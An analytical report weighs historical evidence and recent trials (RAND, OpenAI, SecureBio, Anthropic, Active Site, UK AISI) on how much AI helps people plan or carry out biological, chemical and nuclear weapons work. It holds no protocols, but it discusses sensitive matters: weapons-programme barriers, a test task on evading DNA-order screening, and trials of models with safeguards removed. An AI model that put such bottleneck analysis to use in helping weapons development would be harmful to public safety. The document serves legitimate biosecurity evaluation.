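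The students also had help that a real programme would have lacked. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real team would have had to build the apparatus, get it working and decide whether to believe the readings. That work depends most on tacit knowledge, and the experts did it for the students. Nautilus concludes that scientific know-how wasn't what limited the spread of the bomb. That may be true of designing a bomb, but the experiment couldn't test whether it was also true of the practical work.

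So the experiment's result conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than it appears to. Iraq also had designs on paper, but it did not manage to build a nuclear weapon. Likewise, a test of AI that ends with experts approving a written plan doesn't show that anyone could carry the plan out.

### Biological programmes

Material for nuclear weapons is expensive and difficult to produce, a barrier that most biological programmes don't face. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that their main barrier is knowledge. She compared the large American and Soviet programmes with the smaller secret ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, drawing partly on interviews with people who had worked in the two large programmes.

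Her explanation centres on organisation. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) summarises the causes she identifies, which include factors inside a programme, such as how managers divide the work and whether teams trust each other, and factors outside it, such as political priority, money and foreign help. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following the "correct" procedure, and sometimes to fake results.

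The most informative cases are transfers between sites of the same programme. Both the American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays, repeated failures and high costs when they moved development or production to another place or team. Secrecy between rivals can't explain these problems, because the people receiving the work had the documents, the money and their government's backing. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment.

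But the Soviet Union did succeed in mass-producing pathogens. Eden and colleagues cite a report that put its output of anthrax bacteria at hundreds of tons, and its output of smallpox and plague agents at scores of tons. For a state with enough time and people, missing know-how caused delay and waste, much as it did in the nuclear programmes. The barrier is more serious for a small group that can't sustain years of failure.

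A small group also has to hide, and *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that secrecy hinders learning because it prevents people from sharing what they know. Egert's review goes further, saying there is no example of a programme that puts the world one "rogue microbiologist" away from a devastating attack. The closest thing to a counterexample is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a single Army biodefence scientist had sent them, although he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one person did serious harm alone, but he was an expert with decades of experience in a government laboratory.

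Eden asked whether gene editing, which arrived too late for the book to discuss, would change this, and left the question open. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools, including AI, don't remove the knowledge barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. That has often been true of tools when they are new, but it is less convincing for mature ones such as the PCR machine.

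### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most important case of a group without state backing. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied how the group developed chemical and biological weapons. Their evidence is unusually direct because it includes extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum Shinrikyo copied known weapons in both its chemical and biological programmes. It made sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists discovered in the 1930s, and its biological programme used agents that were already well known. The sarin attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about twenty people and injured many more. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths.

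Danzig attributed the difference to the kind of skill involved. In remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." The cult's leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, so its success with chemical weapons doesn't show that a novice could have followed the recipe.

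The way the group organised its work added to its problems. It moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, lost tacit knowledge in the move. The same thing had happened on a larger scale to the American and Soviet programmes when they changed sites. The group's move also shows that hiding a programme can make its technical work harder.

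Aum makes a good comparison because the same organisation, with the same leader and money, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. Lack of funds or determination therefore can't explain why only the chemical weapons worked. But different people did the chemistry and the biology, and with one case of each, nobody can tell whether the biological work failed because the field was harder or because the staff were less skilled.

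### Why most groups imitate

Most terrorist groups never attempt anything like this. Adam Dolnik compared Aum with three other groups in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) and concluded that terrorists are generally conservative. They rely on guns and explosives, copy methods that have worked for others, and change them in small steps. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how five groups learned. One of them, the Provisional IRA, adapted and improved its home-made weapons over many years in response to improving British countermeasures.

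The few groups that attempt something more unusual tend to have a special reason. Aum's leader was fascinated by exotic weapons and had a doctrine about the end of the world. The group also had money, science graduates and several years in which the police largely left it alone. A group that just wants to kill people or attract attention can use a bomb, and has little reason to spend years on a project that may fail.

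Terrorism researchers also use "innovation" to mean something new to terrorists, even if it isn't new to the world. Aum was highly innovative in that sense, but it was still copying known work, since states had made sarin long before. No well-documented terrorist group has invented a chemical or biological weapon.

Past groups may have copied known weapons because guns and bombs already served their purposes, and not only because they lacked the ability to invent new ones. If so, a tool that made invention easier would change the behaviour of only a few groups, such as those that, like Aum, wanted exotic weapons but fell short for lack of skill. The historical record is a poor guide to how many such groups there would be if the work were easier.

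### How far the history can be trusted

There are very few cases to learn from. *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers five, only one of which was a terrorist group. Fewer than a dozen countries have built nuclear weapons, and they learned from one another, so they aren't independent cases. Almost all the evidence on invention comes from states with large teams of specialists, so there is very little about individuals or small groups.

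Secrecy has also distorted the record. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, much of what people now know about the American and Soviet biological programmes emerged after 1991, and very little was known between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected. The histories also rely heavily on the memories of former weapons scientists, who may overestimate how hard they are to replace.

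Survivorship bias also affects this evidence, and it can make success look either more or less likely than it was. The table of nuclear programmes contains only successes, which makes the task look easier than it was. Small groups that tried and gave up may have left no trace, so the failure rate among terrorists could be higher than it seems. But the record would also miss a group that secretly succeeded and never used its weapon.

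None of these programmes had AI. Written instructions alone clearly didn't help anyone much, but a chatbot can also respond when something goes wrong, which Fuchs's papers could not. The organisational argument may become outdated sooner. It depends on a programme needing many people who each know part of the job, and on secrecy stopping them from talking to each other. If AI could do some of those people's work, a group would need to recruit fewer members and keep fewer secrets from them, although the company providing the AI might notice what the group was doing. The physical work would still need manual skill, and Aum's biologists and Britain's bomb makers had much of their trouble with that work.

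## Trials of AI help on written and computer tasks

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving two groups the same problem, letting only one group use AI, and comparing the results. If the problem only involves answering questions, writing a plan or designing something on a computer, nobody needs a laboratory or has to make anything dangerous. The main trials of this kind are in biology and chemistry.

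### Two trials with the chatbots of 2023

In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three spent seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Specialists scored how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower. Both differences were small enough to be chance, and every plan had serious flaws. The chatbots were public versions with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered the teams, so the trial couldn't measure how much relevant knowledge the models contained.

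*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published the same month, is more useful here because it tested both experts and students. The 50 experts were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and the 50 students had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The written tasks covered the stages of creating a known threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

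Graders also scored the answers for innovation. The scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to them. OpenAI attributed this to people preferring well-documented techniques they could rely on, and to most of the tasks not calling for anything new. That is plausible, since the best answer to such a task is usually a proven method. The innovation scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 could have helped an expert invent something.

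### Novices with the chatbots of 2025

A later study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, found a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people who said they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months answering short questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computational tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

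People in the AI condition could use several of the best models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Everyone else had ordinary web search. The tasks came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and graders had an answer key or marking scheme for every one. There were about 200 short questions, with time limits of 90 minutes to six hours, and the longest computational task took up to 13 hours.

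AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. These two percentages are statistically adjusted, and many of the raw scores were higher. For example, novices' scores rose from 5.1% without AI to 27.7% with it on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens. On one of three shorter computational tasks, AI raised scores from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another, about evading the screening of DNA orders, both groups scored zero.

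The paper's abstract describes the overall result as novices being "4.16× more accurate" with AI. But 4.16 times 5% is almost 21%, not 17%. The figure is actually an odds ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones:

- Without AI, the odds were 5 right to 95 wrong, or 0.053.
- With AI, they were 17 right to 83 wrong, or 0.205.
- Dividing 0.205 by 0.053 gives about 3.9.

Rounding can explain the rest of the gap. For instance, accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would give an odds ratio of 4.15, but novices with AI gave only about 3.6 times as many correct answers. The difference in accuracy is 12.5 percentage points, or one extra correct answer for every eight questions.

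The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI was 4.8%, this range implies an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 26%, which is more than double the baseline even at the low end.

The ratio is so large partly because the baseline is so low. On several tests, each question listed four to ten statements, and people had to pick all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Novices who scored 5.1% with web search may therefore have done little better than guessing. One novice wrote that the sources they found were far too complex to understand, and that AI could have simplified the terms.

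### Did the novices really beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology methods, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

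However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. This suggests that a novice with AI and plenty of time can answer some questions as well as an expert working quickly without AI. Experts with the same AI and the same time might still have done much better than the novices. Many questions were about laboratory work, and answering them is easier than doing the work.

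Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, was the only benchmark where AI didn't help. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a small difference for a task that only 15 people attempted. The paper's appendix describes the target as a novel agent, but the method was already published and the graders had a marking scheme, so the task involved adapting known work at most.

Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because everyone had received the published paper that describes the method. One participant without AI similarly wrote that this task needed AI less than others because there was so little to look up. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tests came from finding and explaining published knowledge, and AI does less for someone copying known work who already has the right document. But a trial with 15 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, and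 the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. The participants also had technical backgrounds, so they may have found the paper easier to read than most novices would.

### The AI often did better alone

On the molecular biology test, AI without a human user scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, it scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. The novices often replaced correct answers with wrong ones or failed to get the correct answer from the model. Most said they had tried to check the AI's output, and about half were unsure which to trust when two models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher.

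The expert hypothesis predicts that beginners will have this difficulty. They can get around it by trusting the model more on questions it can already answer, but that wouldn't work for a new problem on which most of the model's suggestions are wrong.

Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while the best single model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a human adds more on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so the novices' lead may have come from web searches. The researchers also stopped collecting data for the benchmark early, after 18 questions.

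The written comments of 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This result is widely quoted as showing that they had little difficulty. About a quarter of participants mentioned a refusal at some point. The safeguards didn't stop most people from answering the test questions, but this doesn't show how well they would work against someone asking for help with an attack.

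### From novices to trained scientists

AI developers have also run trials of their own models. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers' safety practices, listed such a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme, so the trial tested whether AI helps people copy known work.

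Anthropic's view of its models changed quickly in 2025. In March, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described models that still fell short of the company's thresholds. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May, the group with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the group without it. By September, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) said that the company could no longer confidently rule out significant help to people with basic scientific backgrounds.

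Trials with novices can't show whether a model has reached the thresholds for novel threats, because those thresholds concern experts and well-resourced teams. In 2026, Anthropic reported several trials with PhD-level scientists in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Most participants had no background in weapons or defence.

| Task and model | Participants with AI | Comparison group | Known answer? | Result |
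|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocol for recovering a virus (Mythos Preview, April) | 12 biologists | 6 biologists with internet only | Yes | Better protocols with AI, but none complete |
| Plan for a catastrophic biological agent (Mythos Preview, April) | 10 biologists | None | No | No plan both greatly helped by AI and likely to succeed |
| Catastrophic biological scenario (Mythos 5, June) | 5 teams of three, each with a biologist | None | No | Critical gaps in every plan |
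| Novel chemical agent (Mythos 5, June) | 7 chemists | 3 chemists with internet only | No | Significant uplift, by Anthropic's account |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease (Mythos 5, June) | 3 generalist biologists, each with an AI expert | 3 specialists with the same help | No | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| The same crop task (Mythos 5.1, September) | 3 generalist biologists, each with an AI expert | 2 specialists with the same help | No | Specialists slightly ahead |

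### Better protocols that still fail

The virus trial has the clearest scoring. Biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a task that other scientists had already done and published. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reported that biologists with Claude Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than those with the internet alone, at roughly 64% of the marks compared with 37%. The biologists with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best protocol had two.

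So the size of the uplift depends on the measure. AI raised marks a lot, but nobody produced a protocol that would work, with or without it. The marks may still be an early warning, since the average number of critical failures was 5.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. But progress hasn't been steady, as biologists using Claude Opus 4.6, which came between the two models, averaged 6.6 failures. Some of the difference may come from changes in how Anthropic ran the trials.

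Anthropic also had the model do the task by itself five times. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. On this published task, PhD-level users added little or nothing to what the model could write alone.

### Experts on problems without a known answer

Of these trials, the chemistry trial comes closest to directly testing the expert hypothesis, because trained people worked on a novel threat, some of them without AI. But the comparison group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result. Anthropic also reported that the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature without specialised prompting, and that it was more useful to people with more expertise. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, too, experts gained more than students, although that difference could have been due to chance.

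The biological scenarios suggest a similar limit. All five teams using Mythos 5 chose the same broad class of agent, which one wouldn't expect if the tool helped people find new ideas. In the April trial, the model sometimes developed the ten biologists' unworkable ideas in detail, with no warning that they wouldn't work.

The crop exercises tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. The biologists had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary disease that resists current treatments. This task is beneficial in itself but served as a proxy for weapons work. In June, two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that a model might be reaching the threshold for novel threats.

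With only six teams, though, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The result is no reason to think that generalists with AI are better than specialists with AI. It is consistent with the two being about equal, and so is the September repeat. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, but Anthropic reported that the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and a generalist team received the highest score for innovation. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.

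Every team in these exercises had AI, so there was no comparison group to measure uplift in the usual sense. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and seven of the nine September participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but these are informed guesses. The exercises suggest that AI can give a trained biologist much of the published knowledge of a neighbouring speciality. That closes a skill gap between experts, which matters for Anthropic's threshold, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI helps people invent new kinds of dangerous work.

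Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold, but called the judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and improve the team's chances. It decided that the model fell short mainly because it reliably recombined and extended published work, but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. When the model did go further, people needed their own expertise to separate the promising ideas from the speculation. This is close to the expert hypothesis.

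Outside reviewers have mostly accepted these decisions but criticised the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short, but objects that the decision relied on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party had checked it. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

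### Marking an answer that nobody has

Graders can score work on a benchmark question or a published protocol against a known correct answer. For a novel weapon or a new crop defence, they can only judge whether the plan looks convincing. They might reject an original plan that would work, or approve one that would fail. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't test whether its participants' biological designs would work. Building a weapon to test its design would be unacceptable.

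Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, found a partial way around this in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). He knew a group of scientists was about to publish a report on the dangers of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Before it came out, he asked biologists with graduate training to predict what would happen if such bacteria escaped. Ten of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two used only web search. He could grade their predictions against the unpublished report, which could not have been in the model's training data.

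The biologists with AI did no better than those without it, but a comparison group of two is too small to show much. When one of the report's authors questioned the same model, it reasoned its way to the right conclusions. The model had enough knowledge to work out the danger, but the biologists who didn't already know about it failed to draw it out. The failure of a 2024 model is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which might need less guidance.

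Esvelt's design rules out the possibility that the model had memorised the answer, but the researchers still had to know the answer beforehand. Trials with an answer key can show people reaching a result that is new to them, or even to the public, but not one that is new to everybody.

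## Trials of AI help in a real laboratory

A plan can score well in a written assessment and still fail in the laboratory. To find out whether AI helps with the physical work, researchers have to watch people attempt it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and very few researchers have run them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial.

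### Eight weeks without a protocol

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

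They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three of these formed a core series that modeled, with harmless materials, the main steps of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials and machines they needed. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask another person for help or study at home. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

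The trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
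| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned to test only whether the AI group did better. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would occur about three times in four.

The AI group was ahead on four of the five separate tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result is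 only suggestive. People usually learn this work from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, because if AI gets more people past the first step of a task, the AI group will tend to lead at the next few steps as well. In a statistical model that treats each task as a sequence of steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped novices more with starting tasks than with finishing them.

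### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

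The trial gives strong evidence against a large absolute gain in success from AI, but not against a large relative one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. For the difference in success rates, the counts imply a 95% range from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, well short of the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. So the models of mid-2025 almost certainly didn't enable a large share of these novices to complete the sequence. But the trial can't exclude 7 extra successes per 100 people, which would matter a lot if many people tried.

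After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. The same model gives an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the AI group did slightly worse there, because the estimate also draws on results from the other tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but less so if it is good at some and bad at others, and it seems to have been bad at assembling DNA.

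The copying hypothesis predicts that AI helps novices with exactly this kind of work, so the result is evidence against it, at least for the models of mid-2025. The evidence is weak because a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

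| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be chance. The virologists underestimated how hard their own work is for outsiders, predicting that nearly a third of beginners would succeed with the internet alone.

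The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. It is harder to say whether they also overestimated the ratio of success rates with and without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial's confidence interval includes a doubling.

The result changed the forecasters' views on danger only a little. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, knowing the outcome. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. For an actual repeat, Parry and colleagues report median forecasts of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters thus expected the success rate to stay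 low for years, but whether it does depends on why it was so low in the trial.

### How people used the AI

One possible reason is that the participants weren't good at using AI. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of an unfamiliar machine or failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But participants who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use.

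Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But only the AI group could choose a model, and its votes for AI were split between several. Still, a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to hold the tools, which is hard to explain in text. This fits the idea that physical skill is harder for a chatbot to teach than facts.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

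### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting bench work, participants had to select materials from a list and choose a method, both at a computer. One would expect a language model to be most useful at this stage.

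In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the bench because they lacked hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt.

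| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a right selection | 33 |
| Also used a right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding when they started the hands-on step, and 12 of them (41%) did. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice before they began, and the other 17 had chosen correctly.

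This suggests that much of the blame lies with the advice participants followed rather than with their manual skill. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often suggested the wrong materials for this task. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the right things.

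The participants were also partly to blame. The 2025 models handled poorly written prompts badly, and novices are more likely to write them. Novices are also less likely to notice a wrong answer, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned. Someone with a few years of training might have caught the mistake before wasting a week on it.

The 41% is best treated as an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The figure also describes only the AI group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Even so, it is hard to still attribute most of the failures to a lack of hand skills. That supports SecureBio's side in the dispute over tacit knowledge, although Mak also co-wrote Jia and colleagues' paper, so the two aren't independent.

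### Would the models of 2026 do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they had found in earlier models, and handle poor prompts much better. They suggest a new trial could find more uplift.

That is plausible, but correct advice doesn't guarantee a working result. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (roughly a third) would have completed the DNA task, instead of 12. But completing the core sequence also required producing the virus, which only 18% of the AI group did. Better advice about DNA couldn't have raised the core result above 18% unless it also helped with other tasks, for instance by freeing up time.

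Better models may also help with the other tasks. They could recognise a problem from a photograph, or ask questions that a novice wouldn't think to ask. The reanalysis gives a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but measuring the uplift now would require a trial in which novices use the new models in a laboratory.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

The other public trial with a comparison group is the small pilot at Los Alamos, where three of five volunteers with AI and one of five without it succeeded on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear half the time.

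Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with uplift. Their trial had the opposite problem from Active Site's. Most people could finish the procedure without AI, at least with occasional help from an expert, which left little room for AI to improve the results. A good task has to be too hard for nearly everyone without AI but possible with it, and it's difficult to know whether a task meets both conditions before running the trial.

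They also recommend recording where and why each person gets stuck, because small trials will rarely produce a significant result. For example, they observed that some volunteers said the AI's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis supports this recommendation, since its main finding came from notebooks and chat transcripts rather than the success rates.

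### The UK institute's laboratory work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much larger effect on a different outcome in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It found that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

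Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely. That again treats an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. The institute's summary gives only the odds ratio, so the real ratio of success rates could be higher or lower.

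The headline is also about lab work, while the 4.7 figure is about writing protocols. UK AISI tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the ones its marking scheme rated feasible worked. That makes the scores more believable than scores based on expert opinion alone. The tests show that the instructions can work, but not that the novices who wrote them could have carried them out.

Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. In Active Site's trial, 12 people with AI completed the DNA task, but so did a slightly larger share of the people without it. Without a comparison group, then, the institute's finding isn't evidence that AI helped. The institute said in December 2025 that it hoped to publish more of this work later.

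It also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice when an experiment goes wrong. But the 2025 models it tested struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. This matches what went wrong in Active Site's trial. A model can be excellent at answering questions about laboratory work and still make an early wrong choice that ruins everything after it.

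### Known tasks and untrained people

Every task in these trials was one that other people had done many times, written up and often filmed, and the organisers could check the results against a standard they had set. The trials therefore measure how much AI helps people replicate known work, and perhaps adapt it a little where participants had to fit a published method to their equipment. YouTube was popular with participants, but it would have no videos of a procedure that nobody had yet invented. On original work, people without AI would do worse, but the model would also have less to draw on, so the uplift could be larger or smaller than in these trials.

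The participants were also nearly all beginners, and researchers have hardly studied trained people in the laboratory. There is some reason to expect different results from them, since Anthropic found in written trials that its model was more useful to chemists with more expertise. A trained person can ask more precise questions and reject bad answers, which many of Active Site's novices failed to do, but also needs less help. It's hard to know which matters more without a trial.

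In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explained why such studies are rare. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran. Studying teams of experts on novel designs would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to define, and the work would need closer oversight. It would probably also need many more people than the trial's 153 participants, who produced only nine successes at a known task. Active Site hopes to extend its method to PhD students, which would at least show whether AI helps trained people copy known work.

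## Tests of AI models in biology

Laboratory trials like Active Site's are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly test the model by itself when they decide which safeguards it needs. The model answers questions or works on a computer-based problem, and the developer compares its score with a chosen threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the best example here because it has separate tests for known and new threats. The tests for known threats inform the High rating, which concerns help for novices, and the tests for new threats inform the Critical rating, which concerns help for experts. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet creating completely unknown biological threats and that he worried more about people replicating known ones (Fortune, 2025).

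### Troubleshooting as a stand-in for copying

OpenAI can't ask novices to make a weapon, so it bases its tests on what would probably stop them. It hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. All four High tests therefore cover tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

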